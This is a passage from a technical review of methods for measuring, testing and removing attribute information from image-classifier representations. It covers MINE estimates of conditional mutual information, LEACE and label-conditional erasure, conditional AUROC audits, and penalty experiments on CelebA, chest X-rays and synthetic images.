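The best T scores each pair by the logarithm of its frequency among real pairs divided by its frequency among shuffled pairs. In the toy dataset with F = Y, F matches Z in 90% of real pairs and 50% of shuffled pairs. The best scores are therefore log(0.9/0.5) for a match and log(0.1/0.5) for a mismatch, and the bound equals the exact answer, 0.53 bits. A cruder T that scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch gives only 0.40 bits. With unlimited data, the bound from an imperfect network can only be too low.

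Belghazi and colleagues tested MINE on normally distributed data with known mutual information. Its estimates were almost exact for pairs of single numbers. For pairs of 20-dimensional vectors, they were much more accurate than those of an older method based on nearest neighbours.

To estimate I(F;Z|Y), Seo and colleagues run the estimator twice and subtract I(F;Y) from I(F;Z,Y). Each estimate may be too low by an unknown amount, so the difference can be too low or too high. For networks trained in the ordinary way, they report:

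| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Estimated I(F;Z\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 0.435 |
| CelebA | pale skin | gender | 0.387 |
| CelebA | smiling | gender | 0.126 |
| Waterbirds | bird | background | 0.482 |
| FairFace | age | race | 0.019 |

Within CelebA, the order agrees with the accuracy results, where smiling had by far the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy. The scores are probably in *nats*, the unit that natural logarithms give (one bit is 0.69 nats). Seo and colleagues measured the Waterbirds score on the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so its ceiling is 0.69 nats. This is why the score can be far above the training set's ceiling of 0.29 bits (0.20 nats). The ceiling for blond hair is about 0.62 nats. If the scores are in nats, those for Waterbirds and blond hair are both about 70% of their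 ceilings, so the two networks encode the attribute to a similar degree.

The FairFace score is harder to interpret. Seo and colleagues attribute it to the balance of races in the dataset, which would make race of little use to the network. Seven groups of similar size have an entropy of about 1.9 nats, so a score of 0.019 would mean that the features contain almost no information about race. The score could also be this low because the estimator failed to find the dependence. If a probe could predict race from the same features, that would rule out the possibility that they contain almost no information about it.

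### How far to trust the estimates

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that large amounts of mutual information are practically impossible to certify. If a method computes a lower bound from N samples, and that bound is correct with high probability for every distribution, then the bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats.

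The reason is easiest to see in the Donsker–Varadhan bound, where the average of e^T can depend almost entirely on very rare pairs. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never occurring in N samples. If the samples miss a pair that T scores very highly, the true bound is much lower than the computed one. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a theorem of Belghazi and colleagues about how many samples MINE needs. The corrected number grows exponentially with the range of scores T can give.

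This limit hardly matters for protected attributes, because with 1,000 images it is 18.8 nats, and an attribute with two values carries at most 0.69 nats. *CCMI* (2019) warns of a more practical difficulty, that MINE's estimates are very sensitive to network size, batch size and learning rate. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several families of estimators on artificial data and on real images combined so that the true value was known. Each family did best in only some settings.

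*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that neural estimators can be reliable when the dependence has a simple structure, even if the data have many dimensions. A binary attribute Z meets this condition in principle, because a single number, the probability that Z = 1 given F, contains all the information in F about Z. The network must still learn to estimate this probability from the available images.

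If T is trained on few images, it can memorise the attribute of each one. The bound computed on those images then approaches H(Z), even if F carries no information about Z. Computing the bound on new images avoids this, as it does for probes.

### Testing within each label

Sometimes researchers only want to know whether I(F;Z|Y) is zero. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test can answer this kind of question for all distributions. A test that keeps its false alarm rate below 5% whenever the variables are conditionally independent also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time.

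*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two measurements that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third number. Once that digit is known, the measurements are independent. A test that used fewer decimal places would still find them related.

However, the proof requires the conditioning variable to be continuous, so the impossibility result applies to a person's exact age or a continuous measure of disease severity, but not to a label such as blond or not blond. Shah and Peters note that if the variable takes only two values, researchers can test for ordinary independence at each value and combine the results. One way is to shuffle the attribute among images with the same label, train a new probe, and repeat many times. If the probe trained on the real attributes does better than nearly all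 the others, F and Z are dependent within at least one label.

A shortage of minority images is usually the bigger obstacle. In a test set of 1,000 images from the toy dataset, each label has 50 minority images. Within a single label, a probe that guessed at random would have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of such tests. If 99% of the images followed the correlation, each label would have only five minority images, and the range would widen to about 0.25 to 0.75.

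### What the label alone gives away

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem in terms of privacy. A hospital might share representations of its X-rays so that others can predict a diagnosis Y, but want to keep another fact Z about the patients hidden. If Y and Z are associated, anyone who can predict the diagnosis also learns something about Z, which the paper calls *imputation*. It uses *conditional leakage* for whatever F adds about Z among patients with the same diagnosis.

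They measure the association by the difference in label rates between the attribute groups:

β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0).

The highest AUROC for predicting Z from the label alone is then

1/2 + |β|/2.

In the toy dataset, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the ceiling is 0.9. To see why, take one random image from each attribute group and guess that the one labelled 1 has Z = 1. The guess is right for 81% of pairs and wrong for 1%. In the other 18% both labels are the same, so guessing at random is right half the time, which adds 9% and brings the total to 90%.

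He and colleagues prove that if F is independent of Z given Y, no score computed from F can exceed this ceiling. A probe can therefore exceed it only if there is conditional leakage. The ceiling is about 0.61 for gender and blond hair in the CelebA training set and 0.92 for background and bird type in the Waterbirds training set, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 would be strong evidence of leakage on CelebA but inconclusive on Waterbirds.

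To measure leakage below the ceiling, He and colleagues use a *conditional AUROC*. They compute AUROC separately among images with each label and average the results:

AUROC_cond = Σ_y v_y · AUROC(Z among images with Y = y).

The weight v_y is proportional to the number of pairs that can be formed from one image of each attribute group with label y. For this measure, the probe also receives the label as an input. The best possible probes would score as follows on the toy dataset:

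| Representation | Ordinary AUROC | Conditional AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| F = Y (attribute ignored) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| F = Z (pure shortcut) | 1 | 1 |
| F = both Y and Z | 1 | 1 |
| F = whether Y and Z match | 0.5 | 1 |

The ordinary score has the same faults as plain mutual information. It is high for the network that ignores the attribute, and it misses the last representation's dependence on the attribute. A linear probe would also miss this dependence under the conditional measure, because the probe weights F the same way for both labels. It would rank every pair correctly for one label and incorrectly for the other, so its score would average 0.5.

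For the pure shortcut, conditional AUROC also stays at 1 as the correlation strengthens, whereas I(F;Z|Y) falls towards zero. However, conditional AUROC depends heavily on a few minority images and, like I(F;Z|Y), is misleading when the label is the wrong variable to condition on.

### Erasing an attribute's linear trace

Another way to study what F contains is to remove the attribute from it and see what remains. The method of Belrose and colleagues, called LEACE (for *least-squares concept erasure*), edits a frozen representation in three steps:

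1. Whiten the features to equalise their variance.
2. Remove the direction in which the means of the two attribute groups differ.
3. Undo the whitening.

As a formula, the edited representation is

F′ = F − W⁺PW(F − μ),

where μ is the average representation, W whitens the features, P keeps only the direction to be removed and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is the smallest edit of its kind, in mean squared distance, that makes the group means equal. No linear probe can then beat a constant guess on the data used to fit the edit. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes or new images.

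LEACE ignores the label, so it treats all of the difference between the group means as something to remove. Part of that difference exists only because the label is more common in one group. He and colleagues prove that this makes erasure over the whole population incompatible with erasure within each label:

1. Take any weighted sum of the edited features that helps to predict the label. Let its average be m when Y = 0 and m + d when Y = 1, where d is not zero.
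2. Suppose that erasure within each label has succeeded, so these averages are the same for both attribute groups.
3. The average for a whole attribute group is then m + d · P(Y = 1 | Z = z), and the two groups differ by βd.
4. Erasure over the whole population requires βd = 0. If label and attribute are associated, β is not zero, so d must be zero, which contradicts step 1.

In the toy dataset, suppose that d = 1 and that the two labels stay equally far apart in both attribute groups. LEACE must then lower the scores of images with Z = 1 by 0.8 relative to images with Z = 0 and the same label. For example, the average scores could be:

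| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Z = 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Both rows average 0.1 when weighted by number of images, so a linear probe for the attribute fails over the whole population. But within either label, the attribute shifts the score by 0.8. The two majority groups, which contain 90% of the images, are now only 0.2 apart, so the label is also harder to predict.

He and colleagues prove that the same conflict exists for nonlinear scores, so a more powerful eraser with the same target would not avoid it. They change the target instead. Their label-conditional version, TC-LEACE, removes the differences between attribute groups within each label and keeps the difference between labels. This can require erasing two directions instead of one. Fitting it requires both Y and Z, but the resulting formula can be applied to new images without knowing either.

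### Chest tubes in X-rays

The main test uses CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label is pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Z is whether the image shows a chest tube, which doctors use to drain the air. Having a tube is a sensitive fact about a patient's treatment, not a protected attribute like race or sex.

Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. This makes β about 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. Unlike in CelebA, the association arises here because the diagnosis is a cause of the tube. The backdoor path is tube ← pneumothorax → image → representation, and conditioning on the diagnosis still blocks it.

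He and colleagues computed representations with RAD-DINO, a network trained on other chest X-rays. It was not trained to predict this dataset's labels, so the test measures what general-purpose features encode, not whether a classifier learned a shortcut from this correlation. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained probes to detect the tube on a second, and tested the probes on a third. For each test, they used either a linear probe or a small network, whichever did better on separate validation images.

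| AUROC | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the representation still predicted tube status among patients with the same diagnosis. The conditional AUROC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), above the 0.578 threshold for a result beyond chance, which He and colleagues obtained by shuffling tube status within each diagnosis before training the probes. The representation would nevertheless have passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theorem guarantees, and the attack on all patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 available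 from the diagnosis alone.

The incompatibility proof explains only a small part of this leakage, because it concerns linear probes and the linear probe scored just 0.606 within diagnoses. That score was partly due to fitting the eraser on different patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same images they then probed, the linear probe scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. TC-LEACE reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. Most of the remaining information about tubes was nonlinear, which neither method removes.

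TC-LEACE's clearer advantage was that it preserved more diagnostic information. LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax probe's AUROC by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042, with almost the same conditional leakage. As in the toy example, 73% of the drop under LEACE came from comparisons between patients with tubes and patients without them. LEACE also reversed the original pattern of detection, so that the linear probe detected treated pneumothoraces less well than untreated ones. An audit of all patients would still have rated TC-LEACE as less private, with a score of 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE.

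*Orthogonalisation*, a cruder form of erasure, made the leakage worse. It subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes from the representation of each patient with a tube. Part of that difference reflects the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, the subtraction distinguishes those who had a tube. The conditional AUROC of a nonlinear probe rose from 0.877 to 0.944, and with BiomedCLIP, another medical network, from 0.803 to 0.946.

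The within-diagnosis scores depend on very few images. Each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax, against 3,174 with neither. Comparisons between these two groups make up slightly more than half the weight of the conditional AUROC. Only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax were available for fitting TC-LEACE's direction among 768 features, which helps explain why its guarantee held poorly for new patients without a pneumothorax. He and colleagues had also explored this dataset before they fixed their hypotheses.

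The label also doesn't record the size of a pneumothorax. If doctors are more likely to drain a large one, F could help to predict a tube by encoding size, without encoding the tube itself. So 0.771 is not a clean measure of the tube's own effect on the representation. The distinction doesn't matter for privacy, since the patient's treatment is exposed either way.

### Pairs of labels in CelebA

He and colleagues then tested whether the results hold more generally, using 85 pairs of CelebA labels and treating one label in each pair as Y and the other as Z. They chose the candidate pairs in advance, required at least 100 test images in every group and kept 80% of the people out of all earlier analyses. They used four general-purpose networks: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE.

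After LEACE, linear probes given only F had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people, depending on the network. The conditional AUROC, again from the better of a linear and a nonlinear probe, averaged between 0.860 and 0.900. LEACE left at least 91% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5. These results are much stronger evidence than the chest X-ray results that an attribute can remain when a linear probe fails to detect it.

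Auditing everyone gave an AUROC only 0.003 higher on average than auditing within labels, a much smaller gap than for the X-rays. The gap grew with the strength of the association, to between 0.008 and 0.010 for the top third of pairs by |β|. One pair, smiling and high cheekbones, had a |β| of 0.684 and accounted for about half of this trend, but the trend remained without it.

Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, which helps explain the small average. Even in the top third, the mean |β| was 0.226, compared with 0.77 for the chest tubes. Blond hair and gender were not among the pairs, but their |β| of about 0.22 in the training set is typical of that third. For an association of this strength, the choice between the two audits may barely change the score.

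The hypothesis about TC-LEACE failed on CelebA. He and colleagues predicted that it would reduce the part of the linear probe's loss that comes from comparing people in different attribute groups, averaged over all pairs. That average fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007, but after correction for 12 tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the threshold of 0.05. As the hypothesis also predicted, TC-LEACE did not increase conditional leakage.

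TC-LEACE helped mainly in the third of pairs where label and attribute were most strongly associated, removing about two thirds of this loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third and did slightly worse than LEACE in the lowest third. When label and attribute are nearly unrelated, there is little shared signal to preserve, and TC-LEACE may remove two directions where LEACE removes one.

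## Training experiments that penalise the dependence

Training can discourage a network from encoding a protected attribute by adding a penalty to the quantity it minimises:

average error + weight × penalty.

Training can penalise either the plain dependence, I(F;Z), or the dependence among images with the same label, I(F;Z|Y). If the causal account is right, part of I(F;Z) comes from the backdoor path and remains even when a network does not use the attribute. The conditional penalty should then produce better classifiers than the plain one.

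The toy dataset shows what difference to expect:

| Representation | Uncertainty left about Y | I(F;Z) | I(F;Z\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = Y (attribute ignored) | 0 | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| F = Z (pure shortcut) | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| F constant (records nothing) | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

Both penalties are 0.47 bits lower for the true signal than for the shortcut, so even a plain penalty can help if its weight is small. But the plain penalty is still 0.53 bits for the correct representation. If the error is measured as the uncertainty left about Y, a weight above about 1.9 makes a representation that records nothing score better than the correct one. Under the conditional penalty, the correct representation's error plus weighted penalty is zero at any weight.

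### Crosses and squares

Reimers and colleagues tested this on eight-by-eight-pixel images that show either a cross or a square. In training, every cross is green and every square is violet. In the test images, shape and colour are unrelated. They ran the experiment once with shape as the label and colour as the attribute, and once the other way round.

They measured dependence in three ways. One was mutual information, estimated from each batch of images. Another was the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which checks whether images with similar features also have similar attribute values. The last was the highest correlation that two small networks could produce between a function of F and a function of Z. Each measure has a plain and a conditional version, so they could change the criterion and keep everything else the same. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over 100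 random starts:

| Measure of dependence | Shape, plain | Shape, conditional | Colour, plain | Colour, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| HSIC | 74.4% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 86.7% |

Without a penalty, the network reached 81.9% on shape and 79.1% on colour. The conditional penalty outperformed the plain penalty in all six comparisons, by 3.8 to 27.8 points, and always outperformed training without a penalty. The plain penalty did worse than training without a penalty in four of the six.

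The dataset is unusual because the label fully determines whether an image is green or violet. If Z had only those two values, I(F;Z|Y) would be zero for every network and the conditional penalty would have no effect. Reimers and colleagues used the mean colour of the image as Z, so the penalty can act only on any small differences in colour among the green crosses.

The networks also benefited from unbiased data, because Reimers and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on an unbiased validation set. A developer with only the correlated images would not have such a set. Both tasks use the same training images, divided into the same two classes. When a test image combines a shape and a colour that never occurred together in training, any prediction is right for one task and wrong for the other. If half the test images are like this, training with the same settings for both tasks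 cannot average more than 75% accuracy. Ordinary training averaged 80.5%, so its settings must have differed between the tasks.

They also compared their penalties with four earlier methods, including one that uses an *adversary*, a second network trained to predict the attribute while the feature extractor is trained to make it fail. Because the adversary takes both F and the label as input, the lowest cross-entropy it can reach is H(Z|F,Y), and making it fail amounts to lowering I(F;Z|Y). Reimers and colleagues group this method with the unconditional ones, but it penalises conditional dependence. It reached only 74.7% on shape and 75.0% on colour, so the right criterion is not enough by itself. The earlier methods ran with settings from their original papers, which may have put them at a disadvantage, so the comparison between the plain and conditional versions of the penalties is better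 evidence.

### Cats, dogs and fur colour

Their other experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, with dark or light fur as the attribute. They built 11 training sets of equal size, each with fewer than 2,500 images. In each set, a share p of the dogs had dark fur and the same share of the cats had light fur, so the set with p = 50% had no correlation. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, because ImageNet already contains thousands of dogs. Accuracy on an unbiased test set, averaged over three runs, was:

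| Dogs with dark fur | Ordinary training | Plain HSIC penalty | Conditional HSIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 60% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The conditional penalty beat the plain one in all eight correlated sets, by 2.6 points on average. As the causal account predicts, the gap was wider in sets where the attribute and label were more strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.86 between the size of the gap and the strength of that correlation. But the conditional penalty beat ordinary training by less than one point on average, while the plain penalty did 1.8 points worse than ordinary training. Most of the conditional penalty's advantage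 over the plain one here therefore comes from avoiding the harm that the plain penalty does.

At 0% and 100%, where fur colour and species cannot be told apart, every method scored between 59% and 63%.

### A penalty on CelebA

Seo and colleagues used their measure, I(F;Z|Y), as a penalty with a weight of 5. Since the representation changes during training, they alternated between updating the classifier and updating the MINE network that estimates the dependence.

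The measure is a difference between two estimates, and minimising such a difference can make training unstable. They avoided this with the identity

I(F,Y;Z) = I(F;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z).

The left side is the information that the features and the label together carry about the attribute. The last term depends only on the dataset, so changing the network does not affect it. Minimising the left side therefore minimises I(F;Z|Y), and needs only one estimator. In the toy dataset, the left side is 0.53 bits for a network that ignores the attribute and 1 bit for the pure shortcut, again a difference of 0.47 bits.

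They compared the penalty with *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or *Group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced. Instead of the average loss, Group DRO minimises the loss of the group that is currently doing worst:

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

In practice, it gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses. Like the penalty, it requires attribute labels for the training images. Seo and colleagues also tried random *label noise*, which doesn't require attribute labels. For hair colour, they changed 20% of the labels in each batch, reasoning that noise would weaken a spurious correlation more than a true relationship.

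| Training for hair colour | I(F;Z\|Y) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.435 | 53.2% | 95.1% |
| Penalty | 0.111 | 67.4% | 94.5% |
| Label noise | 0.286 | 66.9% | 93.8% |
| Group DRO | 0.409 | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Group DRO and label noise | 0.270 | 84.0% | 93.5% |
| Group DRO and penalty | 0.045 | 85.4% | 94.0% |

The penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 14.2 points. If the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set, about 26 more of them were classified correctly. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by much more while barely changing the measure. Seo and colleagues suggest that Group DRO adjusts how the last layer uses gender-related features instead of removing them. Refitting only the last layer had a similar effect.

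Label noise and the penalty gave worst-group accuracies within one image of each other, but the measure was more than twice as high with label noise. When added to Group DRO, label noise gave a measure of 0.270 and the penalty gave 0.045, but worst-group accuracy differed by only 1.4 points, or two or three images of blond men. So on this task, the measure is a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy on the worst group.

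The penalty also helped on other tasks. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 72.2%, close to Group DRO's 72.4%, and combining the two methods raised it to 76.9%. For pale skin, the penalty gave 68.7%, well below Group DRO's 84.6%. The penalty did best relative to Group DRO when the hair-colour classifier was trained on older people and tested on younger ones, where it gave 79.7% against Group DRO's 68.1%.

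These experiments do not test the causal account directly, because Seo and colleagues did not compare their penalty with one on I(F;Z). They compared it with a penalty on the classifier's output, I(Ŷ;Z|Y). For hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 62.7% with the output penalty and 67.4% with the feature penalty. For pale skin, it was 60.8% and 68.7%, respectively. These results support penalising the features, but they do not show whether the penalty should condition on the label.

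### A score that is also the target

A low value of the measure is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because the model was trained to lower it. MINE's lower bound can fall because F contains less information about gender, or because F contains that information in a form the estimator fails to find. Öztürk and colleagues found that adversaries can miss an attribute in the same way. Comparing 0.111 for the penalty with 0.409 for Group DRO is also uneven, because only the model with the penalty was trained to lower the measure.

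Worst-group accuracy is a more independent check, and it did not always improve when the measure fell. Raising the penalty's weight from 5 to 10 lowered the measure from 0.111 to 0.046, but worst-group accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.6%. A better way to test the representation would be to train new probes on the finished features, separately for blond and non-blond people.

### Penalising only uncorrelated examples

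Sreekumar and Boddeti deal with the backdoor path without conditioning on the label. They apply a plain penalty only to training examples in which the attribute is independent of the label. These examples have no open backdoor path, so the network is not penalised for predicting the label correctly.

Their network has separate representations for predicting the label and the attribute, and the penalty measures the dependence between the two with HSIC. They tested it on Windmill, the synthetic task with a complicated boundary for the label and a simple one for the attribute. The table shows label accuracy on new points where label and attribute are unrelated. "Resampled" means that correlated and uncorrelated examples have equal weight in training.

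| Training points where Z matches Y | Resampled ordinary training | Group DRO | Resampling and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 70.2% | 71.9% | 78.4% |
| 97.5% | 71.0% | 77.4% | 86.4% |
| 95% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 85% | 71.2% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 75% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 88.5% |

On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the attribute, the relative loss of accuracy on uncorrelated images was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than with ordinary training plus resampling. The penalty may not account for all of these gains, because the method also rewards each representation for depending on its own target. Without that reward, the network could satisfy the penalty with irrelevant features.

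A low penalty can also be misleading because the two representations may have swapped targets. For linear models, Sreekumar and Boddeti show that two useful solutions bring the penalty to zero. In one, each representation contains evidence about its own target. In the other, the representation meant for the label contains only evidence about the attribute, and vice versa. The swapped solution predicts well as long as label and attribute go together, so only its prediction errors on uncorrelated examples distinguish it from the correct solution. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the correct solution has the lower training error when the share of uncorrelated examples is large enough.

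They also trained many networks of different sizes on Windmill without the penalty. Every network that lost a lot of accuracy on uncorrelated points had strongly dependent representations, but some networks with strong dependence lost little. Encoding the attribute seems to be necessary for this kind of failure but not sufficient, which agrees with the Group DRO result on CelebA.

Another family of penalties compares several *environments*, such as hospitals, in which the correlation has different strengths. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses a linear case in which the penalty is

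a² · Δ² · Var(Y)²,

where a is the weight on the spurious feature and Δ is the largest difference between environments in how strongly that feature follows the label. If the correlation is the same everywhere, Δ is zero and the penalty has no effect.

### Why removal can't be free

All the experiments above test on images with a weaker correlation than the training set, or report accuracy for the worst group. Jones and colleagues ask what happens to overall performance when the training and test data have the same distribution, as they do when researchers split one dataset at random. Their proof concerns representations that are independent of the attribute, the goal of a plain penalty. Let F₀ be the representation from ordinary training and F₁ the one from training with the penalty. They define two goals:

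- The penalty is *effective* if it removes attribute information that ordinary training would have encoded. In the training data, I(F₀;Z) > I(F₁;Z) = 0.
- It is *harmless* if F₁ keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label. In the test data, I(F₁;Y) = I(X;Y).

The proof assumes that ordinary training encodes the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. As before, the image consists of disease features and attribute features. The argument has four steps:

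1. If the penalty is effective, ordinary training must have encoded the attribute features. By the assumption, they help to predict the label in the training data, even when the disease features are known.
2. F₁ is independent of the attribute, so it can use only the disease features.
3. If F₁ is also harmless, the attribute features must add nothing to the disease features in the test data.
4. The attribute features therefore help in the training data but not in the test data, so the two distributions differ.

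Step 1 omits the backdoor path. A network that encodes only the disease features can still depend on the attribute if the disease is more common in one group. The conclusion still holds if we assume that ordinary training encodes only the probability of each label given the image. If F₁ is harmless and the distributions are the same, F₁ is enough to calculate that probability. F₀ is then a function of F₁, so if F₁ does not depend on the attribute, neither does F₀, and the penalty had nothing to remove. The same reasoning applies among images with the same label, so the conclusion also holds for a conditional penalty.

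The assumption about ordinary training is the weakest part. Networks often encode features that their task doesn't need, as probes of networks trained on balanced CelebA data showed. A penalty could remove these features without harm. Jones and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a network has too little data or training, and that a penalty might then help it learn from fewer examples. They doubt that this matters much for large networks trained to convergence.

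### Medical images with added bias

Jones and colleagues then trained 660 networks on five sets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They compared ordinary training with a popular adversarial method that removes attribute information, and with a method that removes it within each label. When the training and test images came from the same unaltered data, the adversarial method left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all 11 combinations, as the proof predicts.

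They next added one bias at a time to the training images of one group and tested on unaltered images:

- *Presentation:* they blurred half of the positive images.
- *Prevalence:* they deleted half of the positive images.
- *Annotation:* they relabelled half of the positive images as negative.

The adversarial method clearly beat ordinary training only under the presentation bias, and only where a network could easily predict the attribute from the image. In those cases, it improved the disadvantaged group's accuracy by a few points at most. Where the attribute was hard to predict, it substantially harmed both groups. Across the 11 combinations, the method's benefit rose with how easily a network could predict the attribute. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.60 for the unaltered group (p = 0.01) and 0.56 for the altered group (p = 0.02).

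The conditional method showed the same trends, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.60. This fits poorly with the causal account, which predicts that conditioning helps most under the prevalence bias, where the labels are correct and the backdoor path runs through them. However, that bias was mild. For example, if half of each group had been ill, deleting half of one group's positive images would have left a third of that group ill, so using the attribute would have done little to improve ordinary training. The methods also used different penalty weights, 1.0 for the plain method and 0.05 for the conditional one, and each kept the same settings on every dataset. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how these methods work in practice than about which criterion to choose.

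### Current methods under a strong correlation

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several current methods under a much stronger correlation. In their training sets, 95% of the images followed the correlation, and each label and attribute value was about equally common. The main medical task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. The hardest test set reversed the correlation, so 95% of its images came from combinations that were rare in training.

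*Disentanglement* means separating information about the label from information about the attribute. The adversarial method uses one shared representation. The networks for the other methods had four features, two for predicting the label and two for predicting the attribute. The penalties reduced the dependence between the two pairs, measured by MINE, by *distance correlation* (which compares the distances between images in each pair of features) or by *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). None of the penalties conditioned on the label. Müller and Berens also tried *rebalancing*, which repeats images from the rare combinations of label and attribute until the two are no longer correlated.

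After training, they checked how well the label features predicted sex by comparing each image with its 30 nearest neighbours. This check was separate from all the penalties and used a test set in which sex and effusion were unrelated. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | AUROC for effusion, reversed test | The same, with rebalancing | Accuracy in predicting sex | The same, with rebalancing |
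|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.46 | 0.84 | 85% | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.72 | 69% | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.85 | 76% | 54% |
| MINE | 0.85 | 0.84 | 52% | 50% |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.77 | 82% | 60% |

The causal account predicts the distance correlation result. With correlated data, the penalty partly discourages correct predictions of effusion, and it hardly helped. Rebalancing removes the correlation from the training data, and with it the backdoor path. The same penalty then gave almost complete separation.

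MINE does not fit this pattern, because it did equally well without rebalancing. Its penalty was also unconditional, so the causal account predicts some conflict with the main task. A plain penalty may still favour the true signal over the shortcut, as in the toy dataset, and the weight may have been low enough for this benefit to outweigh the harm. Müller and Berens did not test this explanation, and they did not include a conditional penalty or Group DRO.

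MMD has a more basic problem. As used in these experiments, it measures whether the two pairs of features have the same distribution, not whether they are independent, so two identical copies would satisfy it perfectly. On a handwritten-digit task where the attribute was line thickness, the label features predicted thickness with 98% accuracy after training with MMD and rebalancing, compared with 80% with neither.

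Rebalancing alone gave nearly the best AUROC on chest X-rays, and the small differences among the best methods are within the variation between training runs. A penalty therefore adds little here if the aim is only to predict effusion well. However, the label features still predicted sex with 67% accuracy, so the penalty matters more if the representation should not reveal the attribute. Adding distance correlation to rebalancing increased training time from two minutes to three, while MINE alone took 52 minutes.

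The benefit also depended on how strong the correlation was. On the digits, no method was much better than ordinary training until about 85% of one attribute group had the matching label. At 98%, the best methods raised AUROC on the reversed test by 0.25 to 0.30. On chest X-rays, several methods already helped when this share was between 70% and 85%. These tests all involved a single known attribute. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once training has removed the first.

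## Experiments that change the attribute in the image

The measures and penalties described so far compare pictures of different people, so another difference between the groups can look like an effect of the attribute. Researchers can instead edit a single picture to change the attribute and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. In an early example, *Gender Slopes* (2020), researchers altered the cues to gender or race in a face and tried to keep every other signal fixed.

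Editing the attribute in an image approximates the intervention do(Z = z), which removes the arrow C → Z from the causal graph, and with it the backdoor path. Any difference between the representations of the two versions of the image must then come from the direct path.

With a perfect edit, the two versions are X(0) and X(1) from the definition of counterfactual invariance, and the share of changed predictions is

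P(f(X(0)) ≠ f(X(1))).

In the toy dataset, this share is zero for a network that outputs the label and 100% for one that copies the attribute, however strong the correlation. Label errors don't affect it, because the calculation doesn't use the label. The test also detects that the network in the lighting example depends on the attribute, even though I(F;Z|Y) was zero. But it measures only whether the network uses the attribute, not whether it encodes it, and it misses shifts in the classifier's score that are too small to change the prediction.

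All of this assumes an editor that changes Z and nothing else.

### How editors pick up the correlation

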